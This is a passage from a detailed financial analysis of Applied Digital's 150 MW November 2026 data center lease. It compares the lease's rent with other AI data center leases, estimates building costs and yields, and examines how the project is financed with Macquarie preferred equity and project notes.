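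These values cover only rent and leave out the landlord's running costs, tax and the cost of the building, so they show which lease has the higher price but not whether either is profitable.

### What the renewal options are worth

More than half of each $12.7 billion total comes from years that the tenant has not committed to. The average rent in those years is much higher than in the base term:

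- November: $7,300 million ÷ (150 MW × 15 years) = $3.24 million per megawatt-year.
- June: $7,500 million ÷ (210 MW × 15 years) = $2.38 million per megawatt-year.

The November figure is 36% above the June one. This does not show a further improvement in the landlord's terms, because the tenant will renew only if the price suits it at the time, and a higher renewal rent makes renewal less likely.

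If the contract fixes the renewal rent and the 3% escalator is right, the November tenant would owe $2.62 million per megawatt in year 19. If similar capacity then costs $3 million per megawatt elsewhere, the tenant renews, and the landlord gives up about $57 million a year that it could have earned from a new tenant. If similar capacity costs $2 million, the tenant leaves or bargains the rent down to about that level, and the landlord gets about $93 million a year less than is included in the headline total. In both cases the landlord receives roughly the lower of the contract rent and the market rent.

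For the landlord, a fixed-price renewal option is therefore worth no more than the freedom to lease the building to anyone at the market rate, and usually less. Its one advantage is that a tenant may pay somewhat above the market rate to stay, because moving thousands of servers is expensive and disruptive, and the landlord then avoids a period with no rent. If the contract instead resets the rent to the market rate, the option doesn't give the tenant a bargain or protect the landlord.

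Renewal revenue would arrive late, which lowers its present value even if every renewal is certain. Discounted to the start of the lease, the November lease's $7.3 billion of renewal revenue is worth $1.26 billion at 7% and $0.75 billion at 9.25%. The June lease's $7.5 billion is worth $1.61 billion and $1.02 billion at the same rates. Renewals make up 57% of the November lease's headline total, but at most 31% of its present value at 7%. These present values for the renewals are upper limits because they assume the tenant always renews.

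The tenant may also be able to renew for five years at a time. Data Center Frontier reports that the Delta Forge 1 lease has three five-year renewal options, and the same tenant probably has the same options in its June lease. If the November lease has them too, the first renewal decision, in 2046, would cover $2.1 billion of rent on the 3% schedule, and decisions in 2051 and 2056 would cover the other $5.2 billion.

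Cummins told analysts that the company regards its buildings as assets with a life of 30 years or more. The structures may last that long, but it is uncertain what a hyperscaler will pay in the 2040s for a building designed around the chips of 2028. The tenant will have replaced its computers several times by then, and each replacement is a convenient time to move because it is removing the old machines anyway.

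If one company does hold both leases, the staggered dates would let it reduce its capacity by dropping the more expensive building. With five-year options, it would have decided in 2043 whether to keep the Delta Forge 2 capacity until 2048. In 2046 it could give up the November building, where rent on the inferred schedules would be about 22% higher per megawatt ($2.62 million against $2.15 million).

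## Checking the price against other leases

Applied Digital charged its investment-grade tenants almost the same rent per megawatt from October 2025 to June 2026, then about a fifth more in November. The capacities, terms and values in the table come from the company's disclosures, and the last column is a calculation.

| Date | Campus | Tenant | Critical IT load | Base term | Contracted revenue | Rent per megawatt-year |
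|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From May 2025 | Polaris Forge 1 | CoreWeave (three leases) | 400 MW | 15 years | $11.0 billion | $1.83 million |
| October 2025 | Polaris Forge 2 | Investment-grade hyperscaler | 200 MW | 15 years | $5.0 billion | $1.67 million |
| April 2026 | Delta Forge 1 | Investment-grade hyperscaler | 300 MW | 15 years | $7.5 billion | $1.67 million |
| May 2026 | Polaris Forge 3 | Same as Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | 15 years | $7.5 billion | $1.67 million |
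| June 2026 | Delta Forge 2 | Same as Delta Forge 1 | 210 MW | 15 years | $5.2 billion | $1.65 million |
| November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Investment-grade hyperscaler | 150 MW | 18 years | $5.4 billion | $2.00 million |

The four leases from October to June may have exactly the same price, since a single rate of $1.66 million would produce all four rounded values.

CoreWeave pays about 10% more than those tenants, which adds about $67 million a year across its 400 MW. The most likely reason is credit risk, since CoreWeave is the only tenant that Applied Digital doesn't count as investment grade. The November tenant is investment grade, yet its rent is 9% higher than what CoreWeave agreed to in 2025.

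Because the company has two $7.5 billion leases, the November lease can be its biggest, as Scott described it, only if each building is counted separately. Delta Forge 1's $7.5 billion lease covers two 150 MW buildings, or $3.75 billion per building, while the November tenant is paying $5.4 billion for 150 MW.

### What other landlords charged

Hut 8, CleanSpark, TeraWulf and Riot Platforms all began as Bitcoin miners and, like Applied Digital, now lease data centers to AI tenants. Hut 8's July 2026 lease at its Beacon Point campus in Texas is the best comparison, because Hut 8 (2026) disclosed the annual rent increase and what the rent covers as well as the main terms. The tenant, an unnamed "high-investment-grade company", leased 352 MW for 15 years for a total of $9.8 billion, with rent rising 3% a year. The same tenant had signed a lease of the same size and value there in May.

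The Hut 8 lease is triple-net, so the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Hut 8 expects $9.8 billion of net operating income from $9.8 billion of rent, so it expects to pay almost none of the running costs. CleanSpark's lease in Sandersville, Georgia, is also triple-net, according to The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease*.

The other two leases are with AI developers. TeraWulf's tenant in Kentucky is Anthropic, and Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* gives the terms of that lease. Riot Platforms (2026) described its tenant in Rockdale, Texas, only as a leading frontier AI lab, but Bloomberg identified the tenant as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026).

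All four capacities in the next table are critical IT load, so the averages can be compared with Applied Digital's. The last column is again calculated.

| Landlord and month (2026) | Tenant | Critical IT load | Base term | Contracted revenue | First capacity expected | Rent per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8, July | High-investment-grade company | 352 MW | 15 years | $9.8 billion | Second quarter of 2028 | $1.86 million |
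| CleanSpark, July | High-investment-grade technology company | 175 MW | 20 years | $6.6 billion | Fourth quarter of 2027 | $1.89 million |
| TeraWulf, July | Anthropic | 401 MW | 20 years | $19.0 billion | Second half of 2027 | $2.37 million |
| Riot Platforms, August | AI lab, reportedly Anthropic | 191 MW | 20 years | $9.1 billion | December 2027 | $2.38 million |

Riot's contract is a "Data Center Lease and Services Agreement", and part of the revenue covers running costs. Riot expects net operating income of $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion from the $9.1 billion, so running costs take 10% to 20%. That leaves $1.91 million to $2.15 million per megawatt-year. Riot's headline rate is 26% above CleanSpark's, but the gap after costs is only 1% to 14% if CleanSpark keeps all its rent. TeraWulf's $19 billion may also include running costs, because its headline rate is almost identical to Riot's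 and its tenant is probably the same.

Tenants with weaker credit can also impose costs on the landlord that don't appear in the rent. TeraWulf expects investment-grade credit support for Anthropic's payments. Riot was still finalizing similar support in August and had a $573 million interim loan from Morgan Stanley. Google backed the obligations of Fluidstack, another TeraWulf tenant, and Data Center Frontier reports that it received warrants (rights to buy shares) in TeraWulf in return. If Anthropic's guarantor gets something similar, TeraWulf's shareholders will bear part of the cost of supporting their tenant's credit.

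### Was Applied Digital catching up?

In May 2026 Applied Digital leased out 300 MW at Polaris Forge 3 for an average of $1.67 million per MW per year, and Hut 8 leased out its first 352 MW at Beacon Point for $1.86 million, or 11% more. Both leases run for 15 years, and both landlords called their tenants high investment grade.

Part of that gap comes from the escalator, because Hut 8 collects more of its rent late. The present value of the first 15 years of rent, per megawatt at 7% and at the start of each lease, allows for this:

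- Polaris Forge 3: $14.7 million with the inferred 2.4% escalator, or $15.2 million if the rent is flat.
- Hut 8, May and July: $16.3 million, assuming the May lease has the same 3% escalator.
- Applied Digital, November: $16.7 million with a 3% escalator, or $18.2 million if the rent is flat.

Hut 8 had already got a price 7% to 11% higher than Applied Digital's in the spring. On these figures, roughly 40% to 80% of Applied Digital's November increase only brought it up to Hut 8's spring level.

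Running costs make the November price look even more ordinary. Applied Digital kept 91% of its base rent as net operating income at the CoreWeave building, while Hut 8 expects to keep nearly all of its rent. If Applied Digital keeps the same share under the November lease, the first 15 years are worth $15.2 million to $16.6 million after costs, about the same as Hut 8's or a little less. One building's accounts are weak evidence for this adjustment, but costs would have to be much lower for the November lease to be worth far more than Hut 8's.

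It is hard to tell why Applied Digital was cheaper in the spring. It may have been negotiating for longer, or it may have accepted a lower price to win a large customer and then lease to it repeatedly. Hut 8 may also be building something more expensive, since it designed Beacon Point around a reference layout from the chip maker Nvidia.

### Hut 8's December lease

Hut 8 announced another lease on 1 December, eight days after Applied Digital. The tenant is an unnamed developer of frontier AI models, the announced capacity is 200 MW, and the base term is 18 years. The lease is valued at $7.2 billion, which averages $2.00 million per MW per year, the same as Applied Digital's lease.

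The match is coincidental because the two capacities are measured differently. Hut 8's 200 MW is utility power, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026), while Applied Digital's 150 MW is critical IT load. Hut 8's rent per megawatt of critical IT load must therefore be higher than $2.00 million.

How much higher depends on the design, and the range is too wide for a useful estimate. At Beacon Point, 500 MW of utility power supports 352 MW of critical IT load, but Hut 8 says a redesign raised the IT capacity by 57% on the same grid connection, so the earlier design would have supported about 224 MW. TeraWulf plans 401 MW of critical IT load on 480 MW of utility power. Applied to the December lease, these ratios give between 90 MW and 167 MW of critical IT load.

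Utility power offers a fairer comparison, because Hut 8 disclosed it for the July lease and Applied Digital disclosed it for Polaris Forge 3:

| Lease | Utility power | Base term | Contracted revenue | Rent per megawatt-year of utility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 3, May 2026 | 430 MW | 15 years | $7.5 billion | $1.16 million |
| Hut 8, July 2026 | 500 MW | 15 years | $9.8 billion | $1.31 million |
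| Hut 8, December 2026 | 200 MW | 18 years | $7.2 billion | $2.00 million |

Hut 8's December rate is 53% above its July rate. Part of that gap comes from the December lease's longer term, because both leases have a 3% escalator. Over the first 15 years, the December rent averages $1.91 million, 46% more than the July rent.

A more efficient building could account for some of that 46%. If the December design reaches TeraWulf's ratio, it will power 19% more computers per megawatt of grid connection than Beacon Point does. The increase per megawatt of critical IT load would then be 23%, still slightly more than Applied Digital's increase.

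The site already has power, though, and Hut 8 aims to complete the work in the second quarter of 2027, so the tenant should get its space sooner than in a building due in 2028. The tenant may also be less creditworthy than the company at Beacon Point, and EconoTimes mentions no guarantor. Earlier delivery and greater credit risk would each justify a higher rent, even if prices had not risen generally.

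secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), an automated summary of the regulatory filing, contains a hint about the price of speed. Hut 8 gave notice that about 200 MW of Bitcoin machines belonging to its affiliate American Bitcoin must go. An amended hosting agreement provides for payments of up to about $461 million, most of it over 36 months. Hut 8 is probably the payer, and the freed power probably serves the new tenant. If so, Hut 8 is giving up as much as 14 months of average rent to have the power now.

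Hut 8's announcement put its total base-term leases at $35.4 billion, but EconoTimes points out that the previous $26.6 billion plus $7.2 billion for the new lease comes to only $33.8 billion. The new lease doesn't seem to be the source of the gap, since its expected net operating income of $400 million a year over 18 years is $7.2 billion. The total with renewals has no gap. An existing tenant may have converted some renewal years into committed ones, which would raise the base-term total without changing the total with renewals.

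Hut 8's December lease also provides a check on the escalator inferred for Applied Digital's November lease. Hut 8's tenant has two ten-year options that could raise the total to $21.3 billion. Applying the same calculation to the totals with and without those options gives 3.0%, the rate Hut 8 disclosed. CleanSpark's and Riot's totals also imply about 3%. If the November lease does have a 3% escalator, that would be normal for the market, though Applied Digital's own earlier leases appear to have flatter rents.

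### Why the November price is higher

The tenant's credit quality can't explain the increase. The November tenant is investment grade, like those that paid $1.65 million to $1.67 million, and may well be one of them. A safer tenant should get a lower rent, as the CoreWeave premium suggests.

Location is also a poor explanation. Applied Digital charged the same at Polaris Forge 2 in North Dakota as at Delta Forge 1 in Louisiana, and nearly the same at two other campuses. The November lease's site would matter only if it were unusually desirable, and the more plausible guesses are existing campuses.

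The longer term accounts for only about 6 percentage points of the 21% gap with the June lease, even if the rent rises 3% a year. CleanSpark's lease runs for 20 years and still averages only $1.89 million. If its rent rose 3% a year, the first 15 years would average about $1.74 million, well below the November lease's $1.91 million to $2.00 million.

There's little reason to think the price rose from June because Applied Digital agreed to operate more of the facility or pay for more of its upkeep. Cummins had told analysts to expect higher rates on otherwise similar terms. Such a change could in principle explain the whole increase, though. The increase is $0.35 million per megawatt-year, or about $52 million a year on 150 MW, and Riot's running costs are similar, at $0.24 million to $0.47 million per megawatt-year. With those extra costs, Applied Digital could charge $2.00 million per megawatt-year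 and earn no more than before. The company hasn't published the expected net operating income from the November lease, which would settle the question.

The remaining explanation is a general rise in what landlords can charge, and the timing supports it. Hut 8 (2025) announced a 245 MW lease in December 2025 that averages $1.90 million, with Google guaranteeing the payments. Hut 8's rate then fell slightly to $1.86 million in May and July 2026. Applied Digital's rate was also flat until June, and both landlords signed at much higher prices within eight days of each other at the end of the year.

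TeraWulf's prices rose earlier. In 2025, its joint venture in Abernathy, Texas, leased 168 MW to Fluidstack for about $9.5 billion over 25 years, an average of $2.26 million per MW per year. The Anthropic lease averages 5% more over a shorter term. Assuming both rents rise 3% a year, Anthropic's first-year rent per MW is 14% higher than Fluidstack's.

A general rise in rents could come from scarce power or from higher building costs. Both would raise rents everywhere, so we can't tell them apart by comparing lease prices. Building cost clearly affects rent, though. The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026) describes a ten-year, $311 million lease for 25 MW that Riot signed with the chip maker AMD in January. Riot was adapting existing buildings at only about $3.6 million per megawatt, and the rent averages $1.24 million per megawatt a year, a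 third less than Hut 8's. However, the lease is small and short, so the low building cost may not be the only reason for the lower rent.

Tenants' behavior suggests that power is scarce. CleanSpark's tenant also secured exclusive rights over the landlord's whole 885 MW Texas portfolio, and AMD obtained an option on another 75 MW and a right of first refusal on 100 MW more. Companies reserve power like this when they doubt they can find it later. Data Center Frontier reports that grid studies, transmission limits and equipment shortages can delay new sites by several years.

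Landlords who secured power early paid little for it relative to today's rents. TeraWulf's former aluminum smelter in Kentucky, with up to 480 MW of grid capacity, cost about $302 million, including the seller's retained stake and transaction costs. That is $0.75 million per megawatt of critical IT load, or less than four months of Anthropic's rent. If Hut 8 is paying $461 million to free 200 MW, it is paying $2.3 million per megawatt of utility power, compared with $0.63 million for TeraWulf ten months earlier. The increase is consistent with a growing shortage of power, but the deals aren't equivalent, because TeraWulf was buying an old industrial site and American Bitcoin is a Hut 8 affiliate giving up a working business.

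Landlords disclosed all these rents, and they choose which deals to publicize and which terms to reveal. A vacancy rate for large sites with power would be a better test of scarcity. The hourly price of renting chips is a less direct indicator, but it doesn't depend on landlords' disclosures. On 30 November EconoTimes reported that the rate for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen about 41% to $3.10 an hour. Higher construction costs for new buildings don't make an already installed H100 more expensive to house, so the increase suggests that working capacity is short. The shortage could be of chips as well as powered buildings, and construction costs could also have risen.

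If building costs explain the whole increase, the November building must cost 15% to 21% more per megawatt than the one at Delta Forge 2, and Applied Digital's yield on cost would be about the same. If tenants are paying more because power is scarce, the yield should be higher.

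## What the building costs, how it is financed and what is left

If building costs had risen as much as rents since June, the November lease would leave Applied Digital no better off. A cost of $12 million per megawatt would have risen to between $13.8 million and $14.5 million. There was little sign of such a rise on the July earnings call. An analyst said that Applied Digital's projects still seemed to be running at $11 million to $13 million per megawatt of critical IT load. Cummins did not dispute that range and explained what moves a project within it, adding that construction wages had been fairly steady for six months. Costs may have risen in the four months between the call and the lease, but they would have had to rise quickly to explain most of the increase in rent.

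### The cost per megawatt

The first buildings on a new campus cost the most because the company charges the land, the substation and the on-site power lines to them, and later buildings share these. If the November lease is for the third building at a Delta Forge campus, the building's cost should therefore fall in the lower half of the range. Soil conditions could raise it, since Cummins said that one of the southern sites costs slightly more because its soil needs extra groundwork, and both Delta Forge campuses are in the South. The cost could also rise if the campus outgrows its planned grid connection, because it may then need another substation.

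Other company figures allow a check on the range:

| Source of the estimate | Cost per megawatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Range discussed on the July call | $11 million to $13 million | Reported |
| Debt ratio for the 1,410 MW portfolio | Up to $12.4 million | Inferred |
| $1.59 billion of notes for 150 MW at Polaris Forge 1 | $13.3 million | Inferred, if the notes cover 80% of the cost |
| $2.11 billion of cash from notes for 200 MW at Polaris Forge 2 | $13.2 million | Inferred, on the same condition |
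| $3 billion budget for Polaris Forge 2, spread over 300 MW | $10 million | Calculated |
| The same budget, spread over 200 MW | $15 million | Calculated |

Saidal Mohmand, the finance chief, said that borrowing 80% of the cost of the whole portfolio would produce debt of less than seven times its annual net operating income, which is about $2 billion. Debt would therefore be below $14 billion and the total cost below $17.5 billion.

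The Polaris Forge 2 budget is the least useful check because the company has given the same $3 billion figure for two different capacities. In October 2025 it was for a 300 MW campus, according to *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. In its April results, Applied Digital (2026) described a $3 billion campus of 200 MW. The company had started two buildings totaling 300 MW but leased only 200 MW, so the budget may cover only part of the work on the last 100 MW. Spreading the budget over 300 MW gives $10 million per megawatt, which looks out of date because the notes alone raised $10.5 million for each of the 200 leased megawatts.

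The two sets of notes imply a higher cost than the middle of the July range, and the cost of borrowing could explain the difference. A company that sells notes early in construction pays interest for a year or more before any rent arrives:

- Interest during construction: $1.44 billion × 7% × 1.5 years = $151 million, or $1.0 million per megawatt on 150 MW.
- Fees: Applied Digital paid $172 million of financing costs on $4.96 billion of borrowing in the year to May 2026, or 3.5%. On $1.44 billion, that is $50 million, or $0.3 million per megawatt.
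- Total: $12 million + $1.0 million + $0.3 million = $13.3 million per megawatt.

The company can earn some of the interest back by depositing the cash until it needs it. Even so, the July range probably covers construction alone. The working figures for the November lease are therefore $1.80 billion for construction and $1.99 billion including financing costs.

### Yield on cost

Yield on cost is a year's net operating income divided by the cost of the building, and both are uncertain here. The first year's rent is $231 million if it rises 3% a year, as calculated earlier, or $300 million if it is flat. The landlord kept 91% of the rent at its first AI building, but an analyst on the July call had assumed a percentage in the mid-80s for the whole portfolio. Mohmand said the company sets cautious targets and tries to beat them, and margins should improve as a site stabilizes and as a campus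 adds buildings.

A percentage margin slightly overstates the profit on a lease that starts with low rent. At the first building, which has 100 MW, Applied Digital could not bill the tenant for about $16.6 million a year of running costs. At the same cost per megawatt, the unbilled costs of the November building would be $25 million a year, leaving 89% of a $231 million rent. That is within the range in the next table, which uses the construction cost alone. The table shows the June lease with flat rent, which is the more likely pattern for that lease.

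| First-year yield on cost | $11 million per MW | $12 million per MW | $13 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| November, rent rising 3%, 91% margin | 12.7% | 11.7% | 10.8% |
| November, rent rising 3%, 85% margin | 11.9% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| November, flat rent, 91% margin | 16.5% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| November, flat rent, 85% margin | 15.5% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| June, flat rent, 91% margin | 13.7% | 12.5% | 11.6% |
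| June, flat rent, 85% margin | 12.8% | 11.7% | 10.8% |

In the middle case, $231 million × 0.91 = $210 million, and $210 million ÷ $1.8 billion gives a yield of 11.7%. Including financing costs lowers it to 10.6%.

Five days before Applied Digital announced the lease, Cummins told CNBC that the company was getting "yields in the low double digits" from its customers and borrowing at around 7%, Scott reports. If low double digits means 10% to 13%, a first-year rent of $1.54 million per megawatt implies a cost of at most $11.8 million to $15.4 million per megawatt. Deducting running costs, using the 91% margin, lowers the range to $10.8 million to $14.0 million, which contains the entire July range.

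That agreement doesn't show whether the November rent rises or stays flat, because Cummins was describing the business in general and the older leases produce low double digits by themselves. In July the analyst Mike Grondahl said investors were asking why the 810 MW at Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2 yielded less than competitors' projects. Cummins replied that the company estimates its costs conservatively, and pointed to the long negotiations and rising prices.

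If the two buildings cost the same, the November lease has a better yield than the June one, though perhaps not immediately. If the November rent rises 3% a year, it starts below the June lease's flat $1.65 million per megawatt and passes it in the fourth year. Assuming a building cost of $12 million per megawatt and a 91% margin, the November yield with those increases averages 14.5% over the first 15 years, compared with 12.5% for June. If the November rent is flat, the yield is 15.2% from the first year.

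### Where the money comes from

Applied Digital can't pay for these buildings out of its earnings. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026) puts capital spending in the quarter to 31 August at about $2.07 billion. Adjusted EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and items such as stock pay, was $64.4 million. On 27 July Mohmand told analysts to expect about $600 million of capital spending in "the upcoming quarter". If he meant the quarter already under way, the company spent more than three times his estimate.

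The company puts in its own contribution first, using cash and borrowing from a revolving credit facility, a loan it can draw, repay and draw again. By July lenders had committed $430 million to the facility, with room for another $120 million. The interest rate is 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark overnight rate. The company also arranged a separate $100 million facility with Macquarie Equipment Capital for the early costs of new sites.

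Macquarie Asset Management, the investment arm of the Australian bank Macquarie, provides three-quarters of the equity that each project needs, and Applied Digital provides the rest. Macquarie's $5 billion commitment is a facility for preferred equity, which ranks behind the lenders and ahead of the ordinary owners. Barchart reports a first draw of $112.5 million in October 2025.

In exchange, Macquarie gets a large share of the early profit. Mohmand described a return of 1.8 times the money invested, or roughly a mid-teens percentage a year. Those two figures together indicate how long the money stays in:

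- If Macquarie receives everything in one payment at the end, 1.15^n = 1.8, so n is 4.2 years at 15%.
- If it receives 15% in cash every year and its original money at the end, 0.8 ÷ 0.15 = 5.3 years.

Applied Digital probably expects to buy Macquarie out within four to six years of each investment, long before an 18-year lease ends. If the buyout takes longer, an annual return in the mid-teens would bring Macquarie's total to more than 1.8 times what it invested.

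The company's balance sheet at 31 May included $1.96 billion for preferred and common units that outside investors, presumably Macquarie, hold in a subsidiary. Those investors had put in $1.825 billion during the year. The company also recorded $62.7 million of dividends paid in kind, which it added to what it owes instead of paying in cash. It therefore avoids paying cash dividends on a building that has no tenant yet, but the investors' claim grows during construction. The common units may entitle Macquarie to a share of profits on top of its preferred return, and Mohmand didn't say whether the mid-teens figure includes that share.

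Mohmand defended the arrangement by comparing it with selling new shares or convertible debt, which could cost "north of 20%" when the share price is low. That estimate depends on his view that the shares were severely undervalued. Macquarie's money does not dilute existing shareholders in the parent company, but it costs about twice as much as the project notes.

Bridge loans come next, such as the $300 million loan that Goldman Sachs led for the fourth building at Polaris Forge 1. Applied Digital repaid it with money from notes it sold in June for the same building. A bridge loan lets construction start early, but the borrower then has to sell notes before the loan falls due, whatever the market conditions.

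Most of the money comes from project notes, which are fixed-rate bonds secured on a particular building or campus. Their interest rate is called the coupon.

| Sold | Notes fund | Tenant | Coupon | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | First two AI buildings at Polaris Forge 1 | CoreWeave | 9.25% | 2030 |
| Spring 2026 | 200 MW at Polaris Forge 2 | Investment-grade hyperscaler | 6.75% | 2031 |
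| June 2026 | Fourth building at Polaris Forge 1, 150 MW | CoreWeave | 7% | 2031 |

The Polaris Forge 2 debt costs more than its coupon because investors paid only 98% of face value. The company received $2.107 billion and must repay $2.15 billion. Spread over roughly five years, the discount raises the annual cost to about 7.2%. The June notes sold at face value, so they cost 7.0% before fees.

Applied Digital's debt backed by the investment-grade tenant's lease was no cheaper than the CoreWeave-backed notes it sold a few months later, in June. Mohmand credited the low June rate to the restructured CoreWeave leases and an agreement on credit support, which made the notes safer than CoreWeave's own credit rating would suggest. Market conditions may also have improved between the two sales. The best available precedent for hyperscaler-backed debt is still 7.2%. Mohmand expects "favorable rates"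 for the next campuses, but the company has not yet secured a lower rate for them.

Once a building opens, lenders no longer bear the risk that construction goes wrong, so the company plans to replace its notes with cheaper long-term debt. Mohmand mentioned investment-grade bonds and securities backed by commercial mortgages or other assets.

### What is left in the first year

A rough version of the calculation makes the lease look comfortable:

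- Cost of the building: 150 MW × $12 million = $1.8 billion.
- Debt at 70% of cost: $1.26 billion.
- Interest at 7%: $88 million a year.
- Interest at 9.25%: $117 million a year.
- First-year rent, rising 3% a year: $231 million.

Interest takes 38% of the first year's rent at the lower rate and 50% at the higher one. The 70% is the share Applied Digital expected to borrow for its first two AI buildings, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* from October 2025, but by July Mohmand was using 80%.

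The table below uses 80% and subtracts the other claims on the rent. It assumes a 91% margin, equal yearly payments that repay the debt over the 18-year base term, and a 15% annual return for Macquarie on three-quarters of the equity. The right-hand columns include financing in the cost and have debt of $1.59 billion, the same amount the company borrowed for its last 150 MW building.

| First year, $ million | $1.80 billion cost, 7% debt | $1.80 billion cost, 9.25% debt | $1.99 billion cost, 7% debt | $1.99 billion cost, 9.25% debt |
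|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 231 | 231 | 231 | 231 |
| Running costs | −21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| **Net operating income** | **210** | **210** | **210** | **210** |
| Interest | −101 | −133 | −111 | −147 |
| Repayment of debt | −42 | −34 | −47 | −38 |
| Macquarie's return | −41 | −41 | −45 | −45 |
| **Left for Applied Digital** | **27** | **2** | **7** | **−19** |

All these results are inferred, and some columns are off by $1 million because of rounding. Applied Digital's own stake is $90 million in the left-hand columns and $99 million in the right-hand ones, so $27 million would be a 30% return on the smaller stake and $7 million a 7% return on the larger. Repaying the debt increases the company's equity in the building, but the company can't spend that money on anything else.

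Tax and head-office costs would come out of the surplus. The company's selling and administrative expenses, excluding stock-based compensation, were about $113 million in the year to May. If those expenses were divided equally across 1,560 MW, the share for this lease's 150 MW would be about $11 million, more than the surplus in the third column.

The outcome is sensitive to several of the assumptions:

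- **Rent schedule.** Flat rent of $300 million would add $63 million to the first year in every column, enough to produce a surplus in all four.
- **Interest rate.** With the other assumptions unchanged, the surplus disappears at about 9.5% on the lower cost and at about 7.6% on the higher one.
- **Construction cost.** An extra $1 million per megawatt takes about $15 million a year, somewhat more than an extra percentage point of interest does.
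- **Debt share.** Borrowing 70% instead of 80% hardly changes the amount left, because Macquarie's more expensive money replaces most of the missing debt. At 7% and the lower cost, the surplus falls from $27 million to $24 million, and Applied Digital has to put in $135 million instead of $90 million.

The undisclosed rent schedule matters most. First-year rent of $231 million would leave the landlord little margin that year, but with $300 million it could absorb the added cost of selling bonds on poor terms.

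Cummins's account of the spread also leaves out Macquarie's equity. On the lower cost, the gap between an 11.7% yield and 7% debt is 4.7 percentage points. Debt and Macquarie's equity together supply 95% of the money at an average cost of 8.3%, which reduces the gap to 3.4 points. If the debt costs 9.25%, the average cost rises to 10.2% and the gap narrows to 1.5 points.

### How the position changes over the lease

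If the rent rises 3% a year, net operating income grows by about $6 million in the second year and by slightly more each year after that, while the debt payments stay the same. In the worst column of the table, the shortfall would end in the fourth year.

The economics look much better for Applied Digital over the whole base term. At a 91% margin, $5.4 billion of rent produces $4.91 billion of net operating income. At the higher building cost, debt payments total $2.85 billion at 7% interest or $3.32 billion at 9.25%. Macquarie receives $537 million if it earns 1.8 times its $298 million investment. That leaves Applied Digital about $1.5 billion at 7% or just under $1.1 billion at 9.25%, before tax and head-office costs, along with a debt-free building. The higher rate costs it about $480 million, or 9% of the total rent.

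Those totals assume that Macquarie accepts 1.8 times its money no matter how long it waits. Paying Macquarie $537 million from the building's surplus would take at least seven years, even if the debt carried 7% interest and Applied Digital took nothing in the meantime. If Macquarie were instead owed a mid-teens annual return, its claim would keep growing during that time. The plan therefore seems to depend on refinancing.

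Mohmand said comparable private companies carry debt of more than ten times their net operating income. At ten times the building's $210 million, Applied Digital could borrow $2.1 billion. That would pay off the $1.59 billion of notes and leave $512 million, almost enough to cover Macquarie's $537 million. Applied Digital would then own the building with one lender and no partner, but with a third more debt than before. Interest at 7% would be $147 million a year, so a refinancing this large would help most if the new rate were well below the old one.

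### The funding queue

The November lease is one of several Applied Digital projects that still need long-term debt. Faisal reports that the company expects to finance Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 in the first quarter of 2027 and Delta Forge 2 in the second. On 2 November Cummins said about 800 MW of capacity was still unfunded. Those three campuses total 810 MW, so his figure must exclude the new lease. Adding the lease's 150 MW brings the total to about 960 MW.

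Reports of the announcement give no date for the new lease's financing. Delivery is due to begin in the first half of 2028 and construction takes 14 to 18 months, so work should start by about April 2027 at the latest. The company will therefore need at least some of the money while it is funding the other campuses. If the building is at Delta Forge 1 or 2, it could be financed through that campus's notes. Otherwise, the company could start with its own cash, Macquarie's money or another bridge loan.

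The amounts are large for a company of this size:

| | Capacity | Cost at $12 million per MW | Debt at 80% | Macquarie at 15% | Applied Digital at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three campuses in the queue | 810 MW | $9.7 billion | $7.8 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| November lease | 150 MW | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Total | 960 MW | $11.5 billion | $9.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.6 billion |

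Equity looks like the smaller problem. If Macquarie had supplied all of the $1.825 billion that outside investors put in by the end of May, $3.2 billion of its commitment remained, almost twice what these projects need. *Applied Digital Corp (APLD) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the October 2025 call, says the full $5 billion could in theory support $20 billion to $25 billion of projects. That is roughly consistent with 70% debt: $5 billion ÷ 0.75 ÷ 0.30 = $22 billion.

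Debt is harder to raise. The company sold $3.74 billion of notes in the spring and summer of 2026, and it now needs about $9.2 billion, roughly two and a half times as much. That estimate may be somewhat high because the company has already spent money on the three campuses, but it will probably still want to borrow against that work. Each percentage point of interest on $9.2 billion costs $92 million a year.

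### Is the spread locked in?

Cummins said the difference between yield and interest comes from "locked in contracts". This is largely right for the 600 MW at Polaris Forge 1 and 2, where the tenants have signed, the notes are sold and the coupons are fixed until 2030 or 2031. For the other 960 MW, including the November lease, only the rent is fixed.

There are good reasons to expect an interest rate near 7% on the debt. The company's borrowing rate has fallen by more than two percentage points since November 2025. According to Mohmand, investors have bid up the 9.25% notes since the company sold them, so the same debt would now cost less. The tenants in the queue have strong credit and have signed directly for 15 years or more. Some competitors rely instead on a third party's guarantee that can end after five years, when their lenders must reassess the credit of a weaker tenant. The company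 also expects its buildings, once running, to be worth 20 to 25 times their net operating income, far more than the debt on them.

The notes last about five years and the lease lasts 18, so even a good rate in 2027 would hold only until about 2032. The company would then have to refinance with roughly 14 years of the base term left. That could help it if interest rates are lower and the building is running well, but the new rate will depend on the bond market even with the lease signed. The $1.8 billion cost could also change unless the company has fixed-price construction contracts.

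Lenders are less confident than they were in the summer. Scott reports that CoreWeave bonds were yielding close to 18% on 25 November. Those bonds depend on CoreWeave's own credit, so they are a poor guide to notes secured on a building with an investment-grade tenant. But some investors buy both, and losses on one AI borrower could lead them to demand better terms from others.

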